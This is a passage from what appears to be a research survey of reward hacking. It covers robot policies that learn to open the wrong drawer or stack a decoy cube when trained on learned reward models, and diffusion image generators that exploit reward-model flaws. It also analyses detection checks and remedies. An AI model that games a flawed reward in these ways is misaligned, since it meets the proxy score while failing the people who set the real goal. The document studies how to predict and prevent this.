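The researchers started from a diffusion policy, a network that generates short sequences of movements by gradually removing random noise. After learning from demonstrations, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. They then trained it for 5,040 attempts per run, using Robometer's success probability at the last frame as the reward. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy using the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer was open. The table shows the changes in percentage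 points, measured over 512 test attempts per policy.

| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The success rate rose from 17% to 27%, so an engineer who tracked only that figure would have missed the rise in wrong-object failures. Both rates increased in all five Robometer runs. Robometer led to 9.2 percentage points (±3.8) more wrong-object failures than the true reward, and the small increase under the true reward could be due to chance.

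Robometer's published recipe subtracts 1 from the reward at each step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the attempt when the success probability exceeds 0.6. The per-step penalty removes the incentive to stall just short of the goal, but it also favours ending the attempt early. In a related set of drawer attempts, the success detector reported success on 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of successes. It also did so earlier, on average at step 236 for the failures and step 295 for the successes. Under this recipe, a robot could therefore receive more reward for opening the wrong drawer than for opening the right one.

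The effect also appeared in a second drawer layout with a different starting policy. The researchers compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Across five runs, of the attempts that had first failed in some way other than acting on the wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Training had made the arm better at pulling drawers, but it still sometimes pulled the wrong one.

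The researchers then ran the policies from the first layout on a physical Franka arm without further training. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained groups differed by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points, so the effect in the physical trials is clear but its size is uncertain. All the training took place in simulation. The trials therefore show that the learned behaviour transfers to a real robot, but they don't show what would happen if the robot trained on real video.

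### An average that hides the error

Robometer had looked accurate on the starting policy's attempts. It scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85.0% of the time. This probability is called the *AUROC*, and guessing gives 0.5. But the AUROC was only 0.539 for successes against wrong-object failures, compared with 0.914 for successes against the other failures, in which the arm mostly achieved little.

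The overall figure is an average of the other two, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were not:

$$\frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

Even if Robometer had ranked successes against wrong-object failures entirely at random, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.84.

To find the source of the error, the researchers rescored 3,584 recorded attempts with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, nearly all the scores fell to about 0.01, so Robometer's scores do depend on the kind of task. But when the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than those that opened the top one (0.60). RoboReward had the same problem. Both teams had trained their models on videos with mismatched instructions,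 but this training evidently didn't enable them to distinguish one drawer from another.

### Which outcomes become more common

Poor ranking isn't enough to explain why wrong-object failures increased. The explanation in *CriticHack* starts from the KL penalty. Let $r(\tau)$ be the score of a complete attempt and $\pi(\tau)$ the probability that the policy produces it. Training with a penalty of weight $\lambda$ maximises

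$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[r(\tau)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying the probability of each attempt under the reference policy by the exponential of its reward:

$$\pi_\lambda(\tau) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

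$$J(\pi) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\lambda$. So if the policy can produce any distribution over attempts, the best one is $\pi_\lambda$.

Group the attempts by outcome $c$, such as success or wrong-object failure, and let $p_{\text{ref}}(c)$ be how often each outcome occurs before training. Afterwards it occurs with probability

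$$p_\lambda(c) = p_{\text{ref}}(c)\, \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\lambda} \mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\lambda}]}$$

If the penalty is strong, $\lambda$ is large and $e^{r/\lambda}$ is approximately $1 + r/\lambda$. The formula then becomes

$$p_\lambda(c) \approx p_{\text{ref}}(c) \left[ 1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]}{\lambda} \right]$$

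Under such weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts, even if successful attempts score higher.

On the drawer task, the average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. With $\lambda = 2$, the approximation gives:

| Outcome | Mean score | Share before | Multiplier | Share after |
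|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17.2% | 1.16 | 19.9% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.61 | 14.1% | 1.145 | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 68.8% | 0.93 | 64.0% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both grow at the expense of the other failures, as they did in the experiment.

Even a reward model with a perfect AUROC could cause this. Suppose every success scored 0.9, every wrong-object failure 0.5 and every other failure 0.1. The average would be about 0.29, so wrong-object failures would score above average and increase at first. With the exact formula, their share would rise from 14% to about 17% at $\lambda = 0.5$, then fall to 12% at $\lambda = 0.25$ as successes became more common. A better ranking would eventually help, but if training ended early, the policy could still open the wrong drawer more often than before.

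The effect also depends on the starting policy. If the policy already succeeded 80% of the time and its failures were split equally between the two kinds, the same scores would average 0.59, and wrong-object failures, at 0.61, would have almost no advantage. The drawer policy was vulnerable partly because most of its attempts were low-scoring failures.

The formula is approximate for these policies, because their training limited the change in each update instead of applying this exact penalty. The researchers therefore tested it by reweighting the starting policy's attempts until the average Robometer score rose as much as it had in training. This predicted an increase of 9.7 points in successes and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. Over eight runs, the actual increases were 10.0 and 10.2. Reweighting only makes existing behaviour more or less common, so it can't account for anything new the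 policy learned.

### When success falls

When the penalty is weak (small $\lambda$), the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring attempts. The average score of each outcome then matters less than which outcome is most common among those attempts. If wrong-object failures are the most common, further optimisation replaces successes with them.

This happened in a more restricted version of the drawer task. The researchers froze the diffusion policy, which generates movements from random noise, and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise sequences. In two runs with one training algorithm, successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. Choices trained on the true reward reached 54 and 58 successes, so good noise sequences were available. The results compare only the start and end of training,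 so they don't show whether success rose before it fell, as the definition of overoptimisation requires.

The restricted version also allowed a broader test of the formula, because the best choice among 24 options is easy to calculate. The test covered 26 settings with different tasks, reward models and training algorithms. Across these settings, the predicted and measured changes had a rank correlation of 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for successes.

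Gentler training doesn't solve the problem when wrong-object failures score above average. In the second drawer layout, these failures had increased by 0.7 points after a quarter of the training and by 3.8 points at the end. A stronger KL penalty would slow the increase, but the same failures would still earn above-average reward.

### Predictions made before training

The formula needs only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so researchers can use it before they train anything. *CriticHack* tested this on a second task, in which an arm has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone.

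The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position and largely ignored its colour, so more stacks of the decoy would mean fewer stacks of the target. The average score for decoy stacks should therefore be compared with the average for target stacks, rather than with the average for all attempts. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from the second position, whichever cube it was.

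The researchers recorded a prediction for each of three arrangements before training:

- **Target first, similar red decoy second.** Decoy stacks scored 0.67 on average and target stacks 0.55, so the formula predicted more decoy stacks. Their share rose from 20% to 69%. Training on the true reward eliminated them.
- **Target second, similar red decoy first.** Target stacks now scored higher, at 0.73, and decoy stacks scored 0.52. The formula predicted no increase, and decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero.
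- **Target first, with a red decoy in some attempts and a blue one in others.** Robometer gave blue decoy stacks very low scores, so over both colours the target's position was the better choice. The formula again predicted no increase, and decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero.

All three predictions were correct, but making them required understanding the policy. In the second arrangement, decoy stacks scored 0.52 and the average over all attempts was 0.34, so anyone using the drawer rule would have wrongly predicted an increase. In the third, calculating the two decoy colours separately also gave the wrong prediction for the red one. The formula is therefore most useful when researchers know which behaviours the policy can exchange for one another.

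### A check before training

An engineer can use the same calculation to check a proposed reward. They run the starting policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score all the attempts with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they are compared with during training, they will probably become more common.

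The check correctly predicted the result in all nine studies in which the researchers fine-tuned the full policy, and they made seven of those predictions before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, while a single training run took 5,040. On video from the physical arm, wrong-object failures scored 0.59 while all attempts averaged 0.10, so the check would also have given a reason not to train on Robometer there.

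A simulator can supply the labels automatically, and a person can label a few hundred videos of a physical robot. But someone first has to think of the failure and define it. The check would not have flagged the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp a ball unless the labels separated real grasps from apparent ones. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer has no direct information about contact forces or grip stability, so such failures remain possible. The evidence also comes from only two tasks, both with an obvious wrong object.

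### Putting the other drawers back

If the check gives a warning, the engineer has to change the reward. One attempted fix scored each video under both the correct instruction and one that named the wrong drawer, then subtracted the second score from the first. But the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes, because Robometer doesn't distinguish the drawers well enough.

A more successful method edits the video. After each attempt, the simulator restores the scene at each of the eight frames, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its original position, and renders the image again. For example, if the arm opened an upper drawer that the instruction didn't name, the new frames show that drawer closed. Robometer scores the new frames with the original instruction, so the method needs no labels and no further training of the reward model.

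On the drawer task, editing the frames lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. The new average over all attempts was 0.27, so the check no longer gave a warning. After training on the edited frames, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as with the true reward. On the physical arm, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on unedited frames. Decoy stacks disappeared in the stacking arrangement where they had risen to 69%, and success there rose from 19% to 82%.

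Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre, cut the drawer policy's successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts. Nearly all its successful attempts had nudged another drawer slightly, so they lost their reward too.

Editing the frames removes the reward for moving the wrong object but doesn't penalise the movement, so an arm that opens both drawers gets the same score as one that opens only the middle drawer. The method could also produce misleading images if the task requires moving an unnamed object, such as a box that blocks the drawer.

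It also requires a simulator that can restore and edit every scene, so it can't directly repair a reward for a robot that trains in the real world. For that case, *CriticHack* recommends improving the reward model's training data by adding failures in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene. The paper does not test whether such data would teach Robometer to tell the drawers apart.

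## Image generators: one score for a whole chain of denoising steps

The robot in the drawer experiment received one score for each attempt, and image generators are often trained the same way. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture over a few dozen small steps, and a reward model scores only the finished picture. The training algorithm must then determine how much each step contributed to that score.

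### Each denoising step is an action

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from pure noise, $x_T$, and produces a series of cleaner and cleaner images, ending with the finished picture, $x_0$. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, treat this as a decision process, as an earlier method called DDPO (Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization) does. The state is the prompt $c$, the step number and the current image $x_t$. The action is the next image, $x_{t-1}$, which becomes part of the next state. The policy is the diffusion model, whose network computes an average next image, to which the sampler adds a little random noise:

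$$\pi_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t, t, c),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Because of this noise, every possible next image has a probability that training can raise or lower. The reward is zero until the last step, when the reward model scores $x_0$.

DDPO makes every step of a high-scoring picture more probable. Flow-GRPO, from 2025, applies a similar idea to flow-matching models, which normally follow a fixed path from noise to picture, so it adds random noise at each step. It generates a group of pictures for the same prompt and compares their scores:

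$$A^i = \frac{r^i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four pictures score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Every step that produced the first picture gets an advantage of 1.34, whatever that step contributed.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify meaningless differences. Scores of 0.603, 0.601, 0.599 and 0.597 give the same four advantages, although the gaps are a hundred times smaller. He and colleagues found that leaving out this division reduced reward hacking slightly but didn't prevent it.

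### Layout first, texture last

Early and late steps do different work. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, explain why with a calculation. In a flow-matching model, the image at time $t$ is a mixture of picture and noise, $(1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, where $x_1$ is pure noise and $t$ runs from 1 down to 0. Natural pictures have most of their energy in coarse patterns, while noise is equally strong at every scale. For a pattern of spatial frequency $k$, the ratio of signal to noise is therefore proportional to

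$$\left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^2 \frac{1}{|k|^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number. If $\alpha = 2$, a coarse pattern with $k = 1$ becomes as strong as the noise at $t = 0.5$. A pattern ten times finer reaches that point only at $t \approx 0.09$. The early steps thus settle what is in the picture and where, and the late ones fill in edges and texture.

Uniform credit treats every denoising step the same, regardless of its place in the order. If an early step gives a car the wrong colour and a later step corrects it, a high final score makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. Over many pictures, this effect partly averages out because chains without the mistake tend to score higher, but the model needs more samples to learn which steps helped.

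### Saturated colours, merged bodies and repeated pictures

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared how different rewards affect an image generator. They trained Janus-Pro, which builds a picture from a sequence of discrete tokens instead of by denoising, so their results concern the rewards rather than the denoising steps. The rewards included HPS, a model of human preferences; Grounding DINO, an object detector; and ORM, a multimodal model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. They also combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

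Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores, but the pictures matched their prompts less well and became vivid and oversaturated. Soon after 1,200 training steps, the scores began to collapse. Training on the detector or on ORM made the pictures match their prompts better, but they became plain scenes centred on the requested objects, and their aesthetic scores fell. Under all four rewards, the pictures contained structural errors such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

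To find out why no reward discouraged these errors, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with visible errors. A reward model got a point for scoring the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie.

| Reward model | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
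| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

This result also affects how to read the experiments below. Most of them check for overoptimisation with *held-out* reward models, which the generator did not train on. These are learned models too, often the same ones as in this table. Several, including HPS, PickScore and Aesthetic Score, are built on CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, so they may share its errors. A fall in a held-out score is a useful warning, but a rise doesn't show that people would prefer the pictures.

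Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the trained generators. After training on HPS, the realism rating rose from 0.36 to 0.45 for the smaller version of Janus-Pro but fell from 0.55 to 0.47 for the larger one. The aesthetic rating rose for both. By the definition that compares a policy with its starting point, the same reward improved realism in the smaller version and reduced it in the larger one, probably because the smaller one had more real faults left to fix.

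Loss of diversity is a separate problem. A reward model that scores one picture at a time can't detect whether the generator draws the same picture for every request, so even a perfect reward of this kind could lead to repetition. As on the drawer task, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ multiplies each picture's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$. If two pictures were equally likely initially and one scores 0.1 higher, it becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other for $\lambda = 0.1$, but 22,000 times as likely for $\lambda = 0.01$, so a trivial difference in score can nearly eliminate a good alternative when $\lambda$ is small.

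### A critic for unfinished pictures

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, made an early case that uniform credit contributes to overoptimisation. Their method, TDPO, trains a small network, the *critic*, to predict the final score from an unfinished picture. The credit for a step is

$$R(x_0, c) - \hat R_\phi(x_t, c)$$

where $R$ is the actual final score and $\hat R_\phi$ is the critic's prediction before the step. If the critic predicts 5.5 and the finished picture scores 6.0, the step gets +0.5. Near the end, the critic can predict the score well, so late steps tend to get little credit.

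The researchers trained Stable Diffusion on one reward and plotted a held-out score against the training reward. This is a better test than comparing generators after equal training time, because a slow method could look safe just because it had optimised less. At the same training reward, TDPO generally kept higher held-out scores than DDPO. How often a method updates the generator can explain part of such differences, since DDPO overoptimised more when it made 100 updates per round instead of 2. TDPO also made 100, so update frequency doesn't explain its advantage over the 100-update version of DDPO.

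Zhang and colleagues then reset some of the critic's neurons at regular intervals. Earlier work had suggested that inactive neurons reduce a network's ability to learn, but resetting those neurons made overoptimisation worse. Resetting the active neurons reduced overoptimisation more effectively than a KL penalty did. The researchers suggest that active neurons retain what the critic learned early in training, while inactive ones keep it from fitting the reward's flaws. The experiment is stronger evidence that resetting active neurons works than that this explanation is correct.

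Two methods from 2026 estimate credit more directly. Savani and colleagues complete each unfinished picture in five steps without added noise, then score the result. Each step's credit is the gain in this predicted score, as in RUDDER, so a step that lowers the score counts as a mistake even if the final picture is good. The gains were largest early in the chain, when the model sets the layout.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) turns a copy of the diffusion model into the critic. Ordinary image models have trouble judging blurry, half-finished pictures, but a diffusion model is trained on noisy images. With this critic, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached an HPS score of 0.391, compared with 0.332 to 0.361 with critics built from ordinary image models. HPS was also the training reward, so the higher score shows better optimisation, not less hacking.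 GenEval is an automatic test of whether a picture has the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. When it was the only reward, the generator learned to leave out the background.

The credit each step receives can also vary by reward. *ReCAST* (2026) trains on several rewards and weights each one separately at each step, because some rewards, such as one for fine detail, may be uninformative while the picture is mostly noise.

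### Different goals for different stages

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, go further and change what the model is rewarded for as the chain proceeds. Their method, Stage-Guided Per-step Optimization (SGPO), rewards early steps for moving away from the initial noise. Middle steps get the final score plus a bonus for exploration. Late steps lose reward if the picture departs from what the original model would have generated. SGPO sets the boundaries between stages by tracking the noise level and how quickly the picture's match to the prompt is changing.

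The researchers trained each method until its aesthetic score was close to 6.0, then compared the methods on 12 other measures. These included ImageReward, a learned model of human preference, and LPIPS, which measures how much the pictures differ from one another. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures the distance between two collections of pictures, and a lower value is better.

| Method | Aesthetic score (trained) | ImageReward | FID | LPIPS diversity |
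|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.51 | 0.916 | not given | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 0.897 | 95.2 | 0.601 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 0.676 | 101.4 | 0.517 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 0.998 | 49.4 | 0.653 |

SGPO did better than the original model on both preference and diversity, while DDPO did worse than the original on both. TDPO, which was designed to reduce overoptimisation, did worse than DDPO on 8 of the 12 measures, so its advantage in the 2024 experiments may not hold in other settings.

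SGPO's results may not come from better credit assignment, because the method also adds new rewards. The missing FID for the original model suggests that FID was measured against that model's own pictures. If so, SGPO reached a similar aesthetic score while staying much closer to the original model, which its late-stage reward encourages. An ablation that trained on PickScore, another model of human preference, also suggests that the added rewards matter. The CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, was 0.239 for the baseline, 0.241 with SGPO's first two stages and 0.244 with all three. The late-stage pull towards the original pictures therefore accounted for more than half of this small gain.

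### Penalising only suspicious pictures

The other remedies leave uniform credit in place and change the reward or the penalty. GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, applies the KL penalty only to about the most uncertain 10% of pictures, because penalising every picture also slows learning where the reward is right. A picture's uncertainty is how much better it ranks within its batch on the training reward than on two other reward models, on average. For example, if a picture beats 95% of its batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two, its uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. GARDO also replaces the reference policy with the current one from time to time.

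To preserve diversity, GARDO multiplies a picture's advantage by its distance from the most similar picture in its group, so near-duplicates get little credit. It does this only when the advantage is positive, because otherwise a bad picture could benefit from being different.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on GenEval for 2,000 steps. PickScore and HPSv3, the held-out judges in this table, are models of human preference.

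| Training | GenEval (trained) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO matched the GenEval score of unpenalised training and avoided most of the damage. Its pictures were more varied than the original model's but scored slightly lower on HPSv3, so diversity and quality can move in opposite directions. The ordinary penalty gave the best held-out preference scores and the lowest GenEval score after training. The methods were compared at equal training time, so the results don't show which would give better pictures at the same GenEval score.

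The selective penalty helped the generator learn new behaviour. After training on prompts with up to nine objects, GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 9% for a model trained with a strong penalty on every picture and 1% for the original model.

Two other held-out scores in the study, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, are less independent, because GARDO uses those models to choose which pictures to penalise. The method delays overoptimisation rather than ending it. When the reward was for legible text, extending training from 600 to 1,400 steps raised the text score from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51.

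### Flattening the reward

Some training methods don't treat denoising as trial and error. They compute how each pixel affects the reward and adjust the generator directly, which makes it easy to find tiny changes that raise the score without improving the picture. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, counter this by replacing a picture's score with approximately the lowest score among its close neighbours:

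$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert < \rho} r(x + \delta) \approx r\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\lVert \nabla r(x) \rVert}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose one picture scores 0.90 but drops to 0.60 after an invisible change, while another scores 0.80 and never drops below 0.78. The second picture has the higher flattened reward, even though its original score is lower. Kim and Sim apply the same idea to small changes in the generator's parameters.

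Kim and Sim tested flattening with HPSv2 as the training reward. One direct method, AlignProp, lowered the held-out PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, and adding flattening raised it to 21.53. ImageReward rose from 0.03 to 0.53. The training reward also rose, from 24.9 to 32.0, so flattening improved the optimisation and didn't merely restrain it. With ReFL, a stronger method, PickScore rose only from 21.96 to 22.13. A study with 17 people supported the results, though Kim and Sim consider it too small to be conclusive. They leave tests with methods that don't use the reward's gradients, such as DDPO, to future work.

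### Several rewards at once

Training a generator on several rewards makes it harder to raise the total by exploiting a flaw in one of them. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, first trained a generator on a single reward, CLIP. After 400 steps, its CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while its scores from two models of human preference had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. Of the scoring models they tested, CLIP agreed with human choices least often, 60% of the time compared with 88% for the best.

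Adding up several rewards requires weights, and a single target for all prompts ignores that some prompts allow much higher scores than others. Ba and colleagues therefore generate a set of pictures for each prompt and find those for which no other picture scores at least as high on every reward and higher on one. These pictures form the *Pareto frontier*, and training moves the weaker pictures' scores towards it. A vision-language model monitors training for early signs of collapse and removes any weak reward that causes it.

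Human judges preferred their method's pictures in nearly 80% of comparisons, but only 17% of the pictures beat the baseline on all four rewards, compared with 48% on two. Average scores can hide this, because large gains on some pictures can outweigh losses on others.

Combining rewards also fails to prevent errors that none of them reliably penalises. Hong and colleagues still found structural errors after combining HPS with the object detector, since neither reliably penalises them. Adding a reward designed to detect such errors worked better. For the larger generator trained on HPS, GPT-4o's realism rating rose from 0.47 to 0.66, while its aesthetic rating fell from 0.65 to 0.58. Liang and colleagues report that a second reward delayed hacking, but that hacking returned with enough training.

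### Does finer credit reduce hacking?

Crediting each denoising step accurately leads to the same flawed goal as crediting all steps equally, and may get there sooner. Savani and colleagues' gains add up to the final score minus the score predicted from the initial noise, which the generator can't influence. If the reward model gives higher scores to oversaturated colours, the step that oversaturates the picture gets a positive gain.

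Finer credit could still help indirectly. Uniform credit also reinforces steps that had no effect on the score, so the generator may drift in ways that damage the picture without raising the score. With more precise credit, it might reach the same score with less drift. If this is right, finer credit should give a smaller distance from the reference policy at the same reward, but not necessarily better pictures at the same reward and distance.

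Savani and colleagues ran the cleanest test of credit. They trained the same model on the same reward, PickScore, with uniform and stepwise credit, and it learned faster with stepwise credit. On GenEval, a test of composition that neither version trained on, both scored 0.60 in one setting. In another setting, which used guidance (a technique that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely), the stepwise version led by 0.71 to 0.68. Stepwise credit therefore didn't harm composition and may have helped a little. But GenEval doesn't check for distorted bodies or repeated pictures, and Savani and colleagues didn't compare the two versions at the same distance from the reference policy.

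None of these papers changes credit assignment while holding both the reward model and that distance fixed. Zhang and colleagues match the training reward but not the distance, and Yan and colleagues also change the rewards. Distance could matter a lot, although Liang and colleagues found similar hacking with and without a KL penalty once runs reached similar rewards.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run, because the KL divergence between two denoising chains has a simple form. At each step, both models add noise of the same size to different averages, so the total is

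$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \frac{\lVert \mu_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c) \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right]$$

Researchers could train one generator by giving every denoising step the same credit and another by giving each step its own, saving copies of both throughout training. People would then compare pictures from copies that had diverged equally from the original model. Researchers should repeat the comparison at equal reward, since two methods can diverge by the same amount while changing the model in very different ways. If people preferred the pictures from stepwise credit only at equal reward, its benefit would come from reducing drift. If they also preferred them at equal divergence, stepwise credit would be improving the kind of change the generator makes.
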